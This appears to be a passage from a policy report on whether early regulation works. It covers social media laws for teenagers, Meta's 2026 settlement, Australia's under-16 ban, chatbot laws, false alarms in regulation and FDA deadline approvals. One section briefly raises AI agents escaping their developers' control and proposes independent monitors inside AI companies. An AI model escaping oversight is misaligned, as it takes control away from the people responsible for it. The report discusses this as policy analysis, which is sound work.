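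The delay after 2018 is hard to blame on ignorance. The EU passed the Digital Services Act less than two years after it was proposed. Britain published its plans in April 2019, passed its law four and a half years later and began enforcing the main duties to protect children in July 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Congress had still not passed a general law on how platforms treat teenagers.

Geraghty and Goldstein (2026), in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, count 12 American states with some limit on minors' use of social media. Federal judges have wholly or partly blocked most of these laws under the First Amendment. Laws passed sooner would have faced the same constitutional limits in court.

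### Meta's settlement

In the United States, lawsuits eventually achieved more than statutes. In the summer of 2026, a New Mexico judge found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million and change its apps, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

A few weeks later four other states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. The trial was due to last until the end of October, but on 26 August, the day after the head of Instagram testified, Meta settled with every state except New Mexico and Florida. Reports of the amount differ because there were two agreements. The main one, with 47 states, was for up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026), and a separate deal with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion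 (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the new rules, most of which last for ten years. They apply to users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on feeds and posting between midnight and 6 a.m.
- silent notifications during school hours, apart from direct messages and safety alerts
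- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- hidden counts of likes, and the option of a feed without personalised recommendations
- better technology for finding children under 13 and teenagers who claim to be adults.

Meta will pay about $12.7 billion whatever happens. It owes the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt age checks, a night-time block and a one-hour daily limit, and make matching payments. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the condition also covers Snap. If the rivals accept similar rules, Meta must tighten its own time limit and lengthen its night-time block. The condition gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, which presumably suits Meta. It also addresses the problem that a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

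Twenty years after Facebook opened to teenagers, state officials could still change how it works, as the settlement terms show, so Evins overstates his case when he says that anyone who waits until a technology is everywhere has "already lost control". But the states got less than a regulator might have imposed on a small company. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not cover infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a user scrolls. The personalised feed remains the default. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, but the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and most researchers will not learn whether the changes work. Spread over ten years, the $18 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year, roughly 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

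Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and the Oakland jury never reached a verdict. The size of a settlement reflects the risk of losing in court, so it is poor evidence of how much harm Instagram did.

### How much harm?

The best evidence comes from experiments that pay people to stop using social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. It freed about an hour a day. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts. (A standard deviation measures how widely people ordinarily differ from one another, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.)

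Some of the same economists worked with Meta to repeat the experiment with about 35,000 users before the 2020 election. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. The gain from leaving Instagram was concentrated among women under 25.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares college students who already had Facebook with those who did not yet, which was possible because Facebook reached American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is some of the strongest causal evidence that a social network's arrival can make a whole community worse off, and it was published more than 15 years after the rollout.

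Broader reviews are more sceptical. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that the average mixed very short experiments, in which heavy users may feel withdrawal, with longer ones that tended to find benefits. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The committee still thought particular features could harm some young people, and recommended industry standards and better access to data.

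In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in anxiety, depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, that began in several countries in the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in a review in Nature that the science did not support this. Studies that follow large numbers of adolescents mostly find weak or mixed associations. When they do find a link, it may be because young people who are already unhappy use social media more.

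Part of their disagreement is about what an experiment on individuals can measure. A teenager who quits Instagram loses touch with friends who are still on it, but if everybody quit, they would meet somewhere else. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for all the students at their university, including themselves, to give it up together. If that is typical, deactivation experiments understate the benefit of a rule that applies to everyone. This dependence on what others do also explains how a product can become entrenched even when many of its users would prefer it did not exist.

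The experiments are also weak evidence for this purpose because the participants were adults. Researchers have far better evidence about how leaving Facebook affects adults than about how joining Instagram affects 13-year-olds.

A small average effect can still harm many people in a large population. Suppose that without social media one teenager in ten would have symptoms bad enough to need treatment, that symptoms follow a bell curve, and that social media worsens everyone's symptoms by 0.09 standard deviations. The share needing treatment would rise to about 11.7%. Among roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17, that is about 400,000 more at any time. With an effect of 0.04, it would be about 180,000. Nobody has shown that the adult figures apply to teenagers, or that everyone's symptoms change by the same amount, so these numbers are only illustrative. The true figure might be close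 to zero if Odgers is right, or much higher if Haidt is.

### What Australia's ban has changed

The harm caused by delay is only the harm that an available law would have prevented, which may be much less than the total. Australia provides the first large test of such a law. Platforms there must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts or face fines of up to A$50 million, according to the journal editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). The law does not punish children or parents. Geraghty and Goldstein point out that a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without an account.

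The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 children and their parents just before the ban, and about 1,000 of the same families three months after it began. Its report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), gives the results for children aged 10 to 15.

| | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
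| Children who think most others their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who think those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About a fifth of the accounts had gone, but most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. Some had moved to other services, and the share using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, according to *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* from the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, whose researchers helped design the evaluation. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

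A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, some through fake or borrowed accounts, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, who are a useful comparison because the ban does not apply to them. If use would have risen at every age without the ban, the law had a slightly larger effect than the figures for younger children suggest, but the sample is too small for much confidence.

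The ban failed to remove most accounts mainly because companies did not check ages. Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% told eSafety that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and another 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that in July 2026 testers who had helped to design the age-check system opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. The regulator announced a move towards enforcement only on 31 March, during the follow-up survey, so the survey results describe a law that had taken effect but was not yet strongly enforced.

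For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 adolescents in the six weeks before the ban. Only a quarter of the social media users meant to give it up, and 35% intended to find a way to keep using an account. Adolescents who had used social media had more symptoms of anxiety than those who had not, but whether they had used it accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in those symptoms. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the social media use or the anxiety came first. Bilston and colleagues are now following adolescents through four rounds of surveys, which they describe in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (2026).

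The ban could even make such research harder. Scientists often recruit teenagers through social media advertisements. In *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment*, O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) expect studies to become slower and their samples less representative without this route.

If Australia had passed the same law in 2012 and enforced it as weakly, it would probably have protected few children from harm, though the law might have worked better then because fewer children had accounts and a child without one missed less. The share of children who think "everyone" is on social media has fallen, which suggests that the law may be starting to ease the pressure on children to join because their peers have. Any effect on mental health could take years to appear, and eSafety plans to continue its surveys until late 2027.

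### What would a law from 2008 have done?

American politicians were already trying to regulate social networks in 2006, and their efforts suggest what an early law would have said. In July of that year the House of Representatives passed the Deleting Online Predators Act by 410 votes to 15. It would have required schools and libraries that received federal internet subsidies to block children's access to sites where users create profiles and communicate. In January 2008 the attorneys general of 49 states agreed on safety principles with MySpace, then the largest American social network. The attorneys general were mainly concerned about adults who contacted children for sex.

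That concern was legitimate, but it had little to do with the complaints that states later made against Meta. Facebook added the "like" button in 2009. Instagram launched in 2010 and did not begin ranking its feed by algorithm until 2016. TikTok, whose appeal depends on its recommendation system, became widely available in the United States in 2018. A 2008 statute could not have named most of these features. The school and library ban would also have had little effect once teenagers carried phones with their own internet connections.

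The attorneys general set up a task force, led from Harvard, which reported at the end of 2008 that minors' most common threats online were bullying and harassment, usually by other young people. It also expressed doubts about age verification. Even a law that accurately reflected these experts' findings would have dealt with bullying and left the design of feeds alone.

The children's privacy act was an early rule, but in practice it gave companies a reason to avoid learning children's ages and gave families a reason to lie about them. In a 2011 survey led by the researcher danah boyd, 55% of American parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, although Facebook's minimum age was 13. Most of those parents had helped create the account.

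A broader law could have done more. Three changes were possible in 2008 without anyone foreseeing TikTok:

- Congress could have extended privacy protection to 16. The first version of the 1998 bill had included some protection for teenagers of that age. A recommendation system depends on data about what users do, so a limit on data would have reached it indirectly.
- Congress could have given independent researchers access to platforms' data, as the EU did in 2022.
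- Congress could have made clear that Section 230 covers users' posts but not the design of the product.

By 2008, courts were already considering whether platforms could be sued for failing to protect young users. In May of that year, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit against MySpace by a girl and her mother. The girl had met a man through the site who assaulted her, and they argued that MySpace should have done more to keep underage users away from adults. Thirteen years later, another appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a driver's speed, because the alleged defect was in the product itself. Lawyers for states and families have since used the same distinction against Meta. If Congress had written that distinction into the law in 2008, suits over design could have started more than a decade earlier, and judges could have applied ordinary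 product law to each new feature as it appeared.

These three measures are much easier to choose in hindsight. People in 2008 had no strong reason to prefer them to the bills about predators, and courts might not have upheld them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a 2005 California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could show only a correlation with aggression. A limit on "addictive" feeds in 2008 would have had even less evidence to support it.

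Research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin suggests that Facebook harmed students' mental health before it had a like button or a sophisticated recommendation system, perhaps because it led them to compare themselves with their classmates. If so, a law against the features most criticised today would have left some of the harm in place.

### Are legislators moving faster on chatbots?

By most measures, lawmakers are acting faster on AI chatbots than they did on social media. Instagram had existed for almost 11 years when Britain's data protection regulator began to enforce the first major code on how such services should treat children, in September 2021. California's SB 243, one of the first laws on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

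A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take steps to keep sexually explicit material away from them. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. More states followed in 2026.

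Companies have been quicker too. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. These accounts prohibit romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Instagram was almost 14 years old when Meta gave it teen accounts in 2024. Huamani and Ortutay suggest that scrutiny of social media may have led the AI companies to act faster.

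Congress is again the exception. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. By October 2026, several bills on children and AI had advanced in the Senate with support from both parties, but Huamani and Ortutay report that they were still far from becoming law.

The comparison makes legislators look a little faster than they were, because it depends on the starting date. Counting from 2017, when the companion app Replika became available, SB 243 came more than eight years late. In June 2026 the journalist Ben Smith wrote in *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI* that leaders of both parties were confronting AI before it had become as omnipresent as short videos. Among teenagers, AI is already close to that point. The Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers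 had used a chatbot, and about 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice.

Liability is the most important difference from 2008. Carozza and Nossel (2025) say in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that legal experts largely agree Section 230 will not protect a company from claims over what its own chatbot writes. (Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions.) The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot sued Character.AI in October 2024, two years after its public launch. The company invoked the First Amendment, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead without any new law from Congress.

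It is much less clear that the new laws are accurate. No published study shows that a reminder every three hours protects lonely teenagers. In a four-week trial with 981 adults in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the people who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But people chose how much to use it, so the loneliness could have come first. The few terrible cases that legislators acted on may reflect a widespread harm, or a rare one that needs a narrower remedy.

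Lawmakers also cannot simply copy what states demanded of Meta. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Huamani and Ortutay that a daily time limit is harder to justify for AI because children also use it for tutoring and homework. Outside researchers will also find chatbots harder to study because, as Belli notes, only the user and the company can see a private conversation, whereas anyone can collect public posts to see what a platform recommends. SB 243's reporting duty may therefore be more valuable than its reminders, although a count of crisis referrals provides far less information than the platform data that researchers in the EU can now access.

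### From social media to tail risks

Schiff cited the failure on social media mainly as a reason to act on frontier AI, including agents that escape their developers' control. The comparison supports only part of his argument.

Britain's experience does support starting legislative work early. It took more than six years to get from a published plan to enforceable duties for children, even though most politicians agreed on the aim. If a dangerous AI capability could develop within months, as in Gan's scenario, a legislature that starts drafting when the capability appears will finish far too late.

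The history of social media also gives lawmakers little reason to wait until researchers agree. Billions of people have used social media for up to two decades, and scientists still dispute whether it harms the average teenager. According to the Bradford study *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, policymakers will probably act before there is conclusive evidence of effects on the population. Researchers have even less to measure when a catastrophe has never happened.

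But a missed harm from one technology is not evidence of how likely another is to cause a catastrophe. Social media did whatever damage it did gradually and in public view, and the worst American delays came after Congress had been warned. Regulators could still intervene in 2026, which they could not do after an irreversible loss of control of AI. That difference is a reason to act earlier on tail risks if they are real, but the case for doing so has to rest on evidence or theory about AI, not on Facebook's record.

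The record is more useful as a guide to what an early law should contain. Rules about specific features or fears would have become outdated after 2008, while access to data and clear liability would have helped with almost any harm that followed. Belli complains that both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act rely mainly on companies' own tests and disclosures, much as the public once relied on Facebook's account of its research. Schiff's most specific proposal is to require independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Legislators could justify this requirement without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

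Lawmakers would need a stronger case to stop development altogether than to require a monitor. In September 2026 Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If such an order were based on a mistaken fear, the public would lose any benefits those models could have brought in the meantime, whereas an unnecessary monitor would mostly waste a salary and some of the engineers' time.

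## How often are early warnings wrong, and does haste cause mistakes?

The case for legislating early is weaker if most early warnings are false, or if officials make more mistakes when they hurry. Nobody has measured either for technology law as a whole, but researchers have counted false alarms in environmental and health regulation and have followed up drugs that regulators approved in a rush. Fewer studies examine statutes that legislatures passed after a crisis.

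### The search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections of cases in which authorities might have prevented harm by acting sooner. The first, from 2001, had 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second has 20, including studies of leaded petrol and mercury poisoning, according to IISD (2013).

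All the cases in the first volume are missed harms. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner therefore searched for false alarms themselves. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they identified 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from books by critics of excessive regulation.

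Hansen and Tickner describe the method in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They count a case as a false alarm only if it meets two conditions. First, an authority must have suspected a risk and imposed some measure against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Second, later evidence must give at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national reviews, and at individual journal articles only if there were no reviews.

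| Classification | Cases | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence indicates that the activity was harmful | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No authority acted on the warning | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one harm and ignored others | Nuclear power |
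| Risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The case meets both conditions | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

The swine flu case shows why acting on a false alarm is not always foolish. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was more common among them.

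One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have let the government vaccinate people later if necessary, at a modest cost. The committee never properly discussed the idea, apparently because the head of the Center for Disease Control thought it would take too long to distribute the vaccine once people fell ill. He had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks.

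The other three false alarms did less obvious damage. The Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to ruin much of the harvest. From 1977, products containing the sweetener saccharin had to carry a cancer warning because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, though the mechanism does not seem to matter in humans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for most of two decades.

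Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and suggest that officials can catch them quickly. The swine flu programme ended within a year, but Congress did not remove the saccharin warning until 2000, and the mistake over irradiation took almost as long to correct. Their short list of cases therefore gives little evidence that mistaken rules disappear quickly.

### Why the count is so low

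Four out of 88 is about 5%, but the 88 cases are ones that critics alleged were false alarms, so the figure doesn't measure the share of early regulations that prove unnecessary. If anything, a list compiled by critics should contain more false alarms than a random sample of regulations, so the low figure weakens the critics' case. However, the two conditions make it very hard for a case to qualify as a false alarm.

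The main difficulty is proving that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Most disputed cases will therefore stay in the "jury is still out" group, sometimes for decades. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, the share of false alarms rises to one in eight. The evidence on some unresolved cases has also developed since 2013. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used them for ten years or more.

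Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that Hansen and his colleagues labelled risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and sometimes treated a statistical association as a known cause. Under these criteria, false alarms could be counted as real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they remain confident that the literature contains few genuine false alarms.

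They also leave out two kinds of mistake that matter to legislators. They do not count a rule as a false alarm if the risk is real but far too small to justify the cost, nor do they count a warning that causes damage without leading to regulation. They list the mistaken claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an unregulated alarm, although it led many British parents not to vaccinate their children.

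Counting warnings instead of regulations gives a very different figure. Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, an error rate of 42%, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was right. These 31 were prominent controversies, so 42% is not the error rate for warnings in general either.

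Two selection effects distort every count of mistaken warnings. The first is that successful prevention can look like a false alarm, a problem that also arose in the dispute over recombinant DNA. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. Americans know she was right because other countries had allowed the drug, and it caused severe birth defects, including deformed limbs, in thousands of children there. If every country had refused it, critics might now cite thalidomide as a useful medicine blocked by excessive caution.

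The other effect makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 products each attract an early warning and ten of them prove harmful. A historian who starts with those ten will find a warning every time. The first *Late lessons* volume chooses its cases this way, starting with known disasters. The 90 mistaken warnings are easy to miss, especially if nobody acted on them. The *Late lessons* cases are good evidence that authorities often ignore sound warnings, but they don't show how often a new warning is sound.

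### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approval is the best place to study haste, because regulators make many similar decisions and doctors later report how the drugs affect patients. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline of six months for the most important drugs and 12 months, later ten, for the rest. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

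In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine that compared drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They checked whether each drug later left the market because it was unsafe or had to carry a "black box" on its label, the FDA's strongest warning.

FDA officials found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said many more were missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the figures before and after the correction.

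| | Safety problems in drugs approved near a deadline | Safety problems in other drugs | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected study | 15% | 5% | 3.4 |

(The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The ratios here come from the rounded percentages.) The correction made the effect much smaller but did not remove it. The corrected result also depends on few drugs, about 13 of the 88 near a deadline (15%) and about 11 of the other 226 (5%). Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, challenged the study in a letter to the same journal.

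*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) later found the same pattern with more data. Carpenter and colleagues first checked whether the deadlines changed the agency's behaviour. For important drugs still under review, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. Before 1992, the chance of approval had not peaked in the sixth month. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, a shift that is hard to explain by differences in the drugs themselves.

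Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the two months before a review deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is much less certain. These estimates adjust for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, but drugs that were difficult to assess for other reasons might still have taken longer to review and caused more problems afterwards.

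Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm occurs when a deadline cuts short the final stage of a review, in which officials decide what the label should tell doctors and how to manage known risks. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where no law set the date. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and the drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths.

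Faster reviews may still have done more good than harm overall. Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews after 1992 saved well over 100,000 years of life by bringing good drugs to patients sooner, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of about 56,000 at most. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines could bring a net benefit. The two findings are compatible because faster reviews can be beneficial overall even if rushing the last few weeks does some harm.

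### Drugs approved on early evidence

The FDA can also act early by accepting weaker evidence. Since 1992 its accelerated approval programme has let companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that the drug helps.

Accelerated approval of cancer drugs has had mixed results. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022, each for a particular use of a drug. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still pending. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer. A drug can still help patients without extending their lives, and on a broader scale that includes side effects and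 quality of life, 46 of the 98 trials that could be scored showed a high benefit.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the value of early access for patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. From 2012 to 2020, about 179,000 patients received drugs under 90 accelerated approvals before the FDA reached a final decision or the study period ended. About 45% of them got a drug that was later shown to extend life, and 17% got one for a use that was eventually withdrawn. Early access added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 for each year of life gained.

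Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the extra years. A regulator who refused all 90 until the final trials finished would have spared many patients a useless drug, but would also have withheld those three. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the programme is worthwhile. The same applies to early warnings, because one correct warning about something like asbestos could outweigh many false alarms that did little harm.

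Mistakes in the programme last for years. Half of the withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues studied took more than 3.8 years. Conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial had already begun when the FDA first approved the drug, and 5.6 years if it had not. A company with a drug already on sale has little reason to finish its confirmatory trial quickly. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026), 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the time limit for their trials.

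Unlike most other technologies, a drug needs approval before sale, so a hasty decision lets a product through too soon. AI developers can usually release a product without permission, so a hasty AI law is more likely to restrict something without good reason. The drug studies support the general claim that rushed decisions are worse, but they do not show that rushed decisions produce more false alarms.

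### Laws passed after a crisis

Legislation is much harder to study because each law is different and there is seldom a comparison group. The best-known dispute is about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed almost unanimously in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act tightened the rules on auditing and corporate governance for companies listed on American stock markets.

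In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the law professor Roberta Romano criticized four of the Act's requirements: fully independent audit committees, limits on the other services auditors may sell their clients, a ban on company loans to executives, and personal certification of the accounts by senior executives. She argued that research already available in 2002 gave little reason to expect these requirements to work. In her view, Congress ignored that research because members needed to act quickly before an election and picked up proposals that reformers had been promoting for years.

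John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and reached a less damning conclusion. The direct costs were substantial but fell over time, partly because regulators simplified the auditing rules in 2007. Financial reporting seems to have improved, but Coates and Srinivasan thought there was only weak evidence that the act was the cause. They also thought research had not settled whether its benefits exceeded its costs. One reason is that the act applied to almost every listed company at about the same time, which left few similar companies to compare them with.

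Their review undermines the claim that haste produced an obvious failure. After a decade and more than 120 studies, nobody could say with confidence whether the law had done more good than harm. The review does not refute Romano's complaint about how Congress made the law, since a badly prepared law can still turn out tolerably well.

In *From Weber to Kafka* (2021), Gabriele Gratton, Luigi Guiso, Claudio Michelacci and Massimo Morelli studied the quantity of legislation. In their model, voters want competent reformers but can judge a law only after the civil service has put it into effect. If that takes longer than a politician's time in office, an incompetent one can pass a bad law and still look like a reformer. The extra laws then overload the civil service, which delays the results of later laws and makes bad ones even harder to detect. Political instability worsens the problem by shortening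 the time politicians expect to stay in office.

Italy fits the model, since it produced more poor-quality legislation and its bureaucracy became less efficient after its old party system collapsed in the early 1990s. But Italy is only one country, and much else changed there at the same time. The study is also about politicians' incentives, not how long they spend on each bill. Still, the same incentive probably applies to AI laws whose main duties begin after the next election, because legislators can take credit for them before anybody knows whether they work.

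### Can these figures tell us anything about AI?

The figures for false alarms do not apply well to digital technology. Nearly all of the 88 cases concern chemicals, food, medicines or radiation, where scientists can often measure a dose and look for an illness. Even so, they could not settle 32 of the cases. Warnings about social media would also count as unsettled today, after two decades of use. Digital products also change more than drugs do. A drug stays the same after approval, but a company can change an AI model or a recommendation system every week, so a study of last year's version may not apply to the current one.

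The findings about haste probably transfer better, because they concern how officials behave rather than how drugs work. There is no obvious reason why people drafting an AI rule would be immune to the pressure that affects drug reviewers in the last weeks before a deadline. This is another reason to start work early, since a crisis creates the tightest deadline, as it did in 2002.

Past false alarms are very weak evidence about whether a warning of an unprecedented catastrophe is right. If 30 comparable warnings had all proved false, the chance that the next one is right could still be as high as about 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, which is roughly three divided by the number of warnings. Lowering that limit to one in 10 million, the crude ceiling that Price borrowed from aviation, would take about 30 million false warnings. A record of warnings about human extinction can contain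 only false or unresolved ones, because nobody would be left to record a true one.

The record therefore cannot rule out a catastrophe from AI, but a failure to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen.

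## What have early digital laws got wrong?

Laws on data, websites and AI are a closer guide to future AI rules than decisions on flu vaccines or cancer drugs. Legislators spent more than four years on one of these laws and about four weeks on another, so haste cannot explain all their faults, although critics have called nearly all of them rushed.

### Privacy: the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people rights to see, correct and delete it. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, legislators adopted it in April 2016 and it took effect in May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive, so it was early only compared with most other countries' laws.

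The largest measured loss is in mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new ones removes some that would have become popular. The paper estimates that consumers' total benefit from apps falls by about a third in the long run. That estimate does not count the value of privacy, and because the Play Store serves the whole world, the study had no clearly unaffected group of apps for comparison.

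Investors also put less money into young EU technology companies after the GDPR took effect. A 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman found that, relative to the United States, the number of deals fell by 17.6% and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. It covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be.

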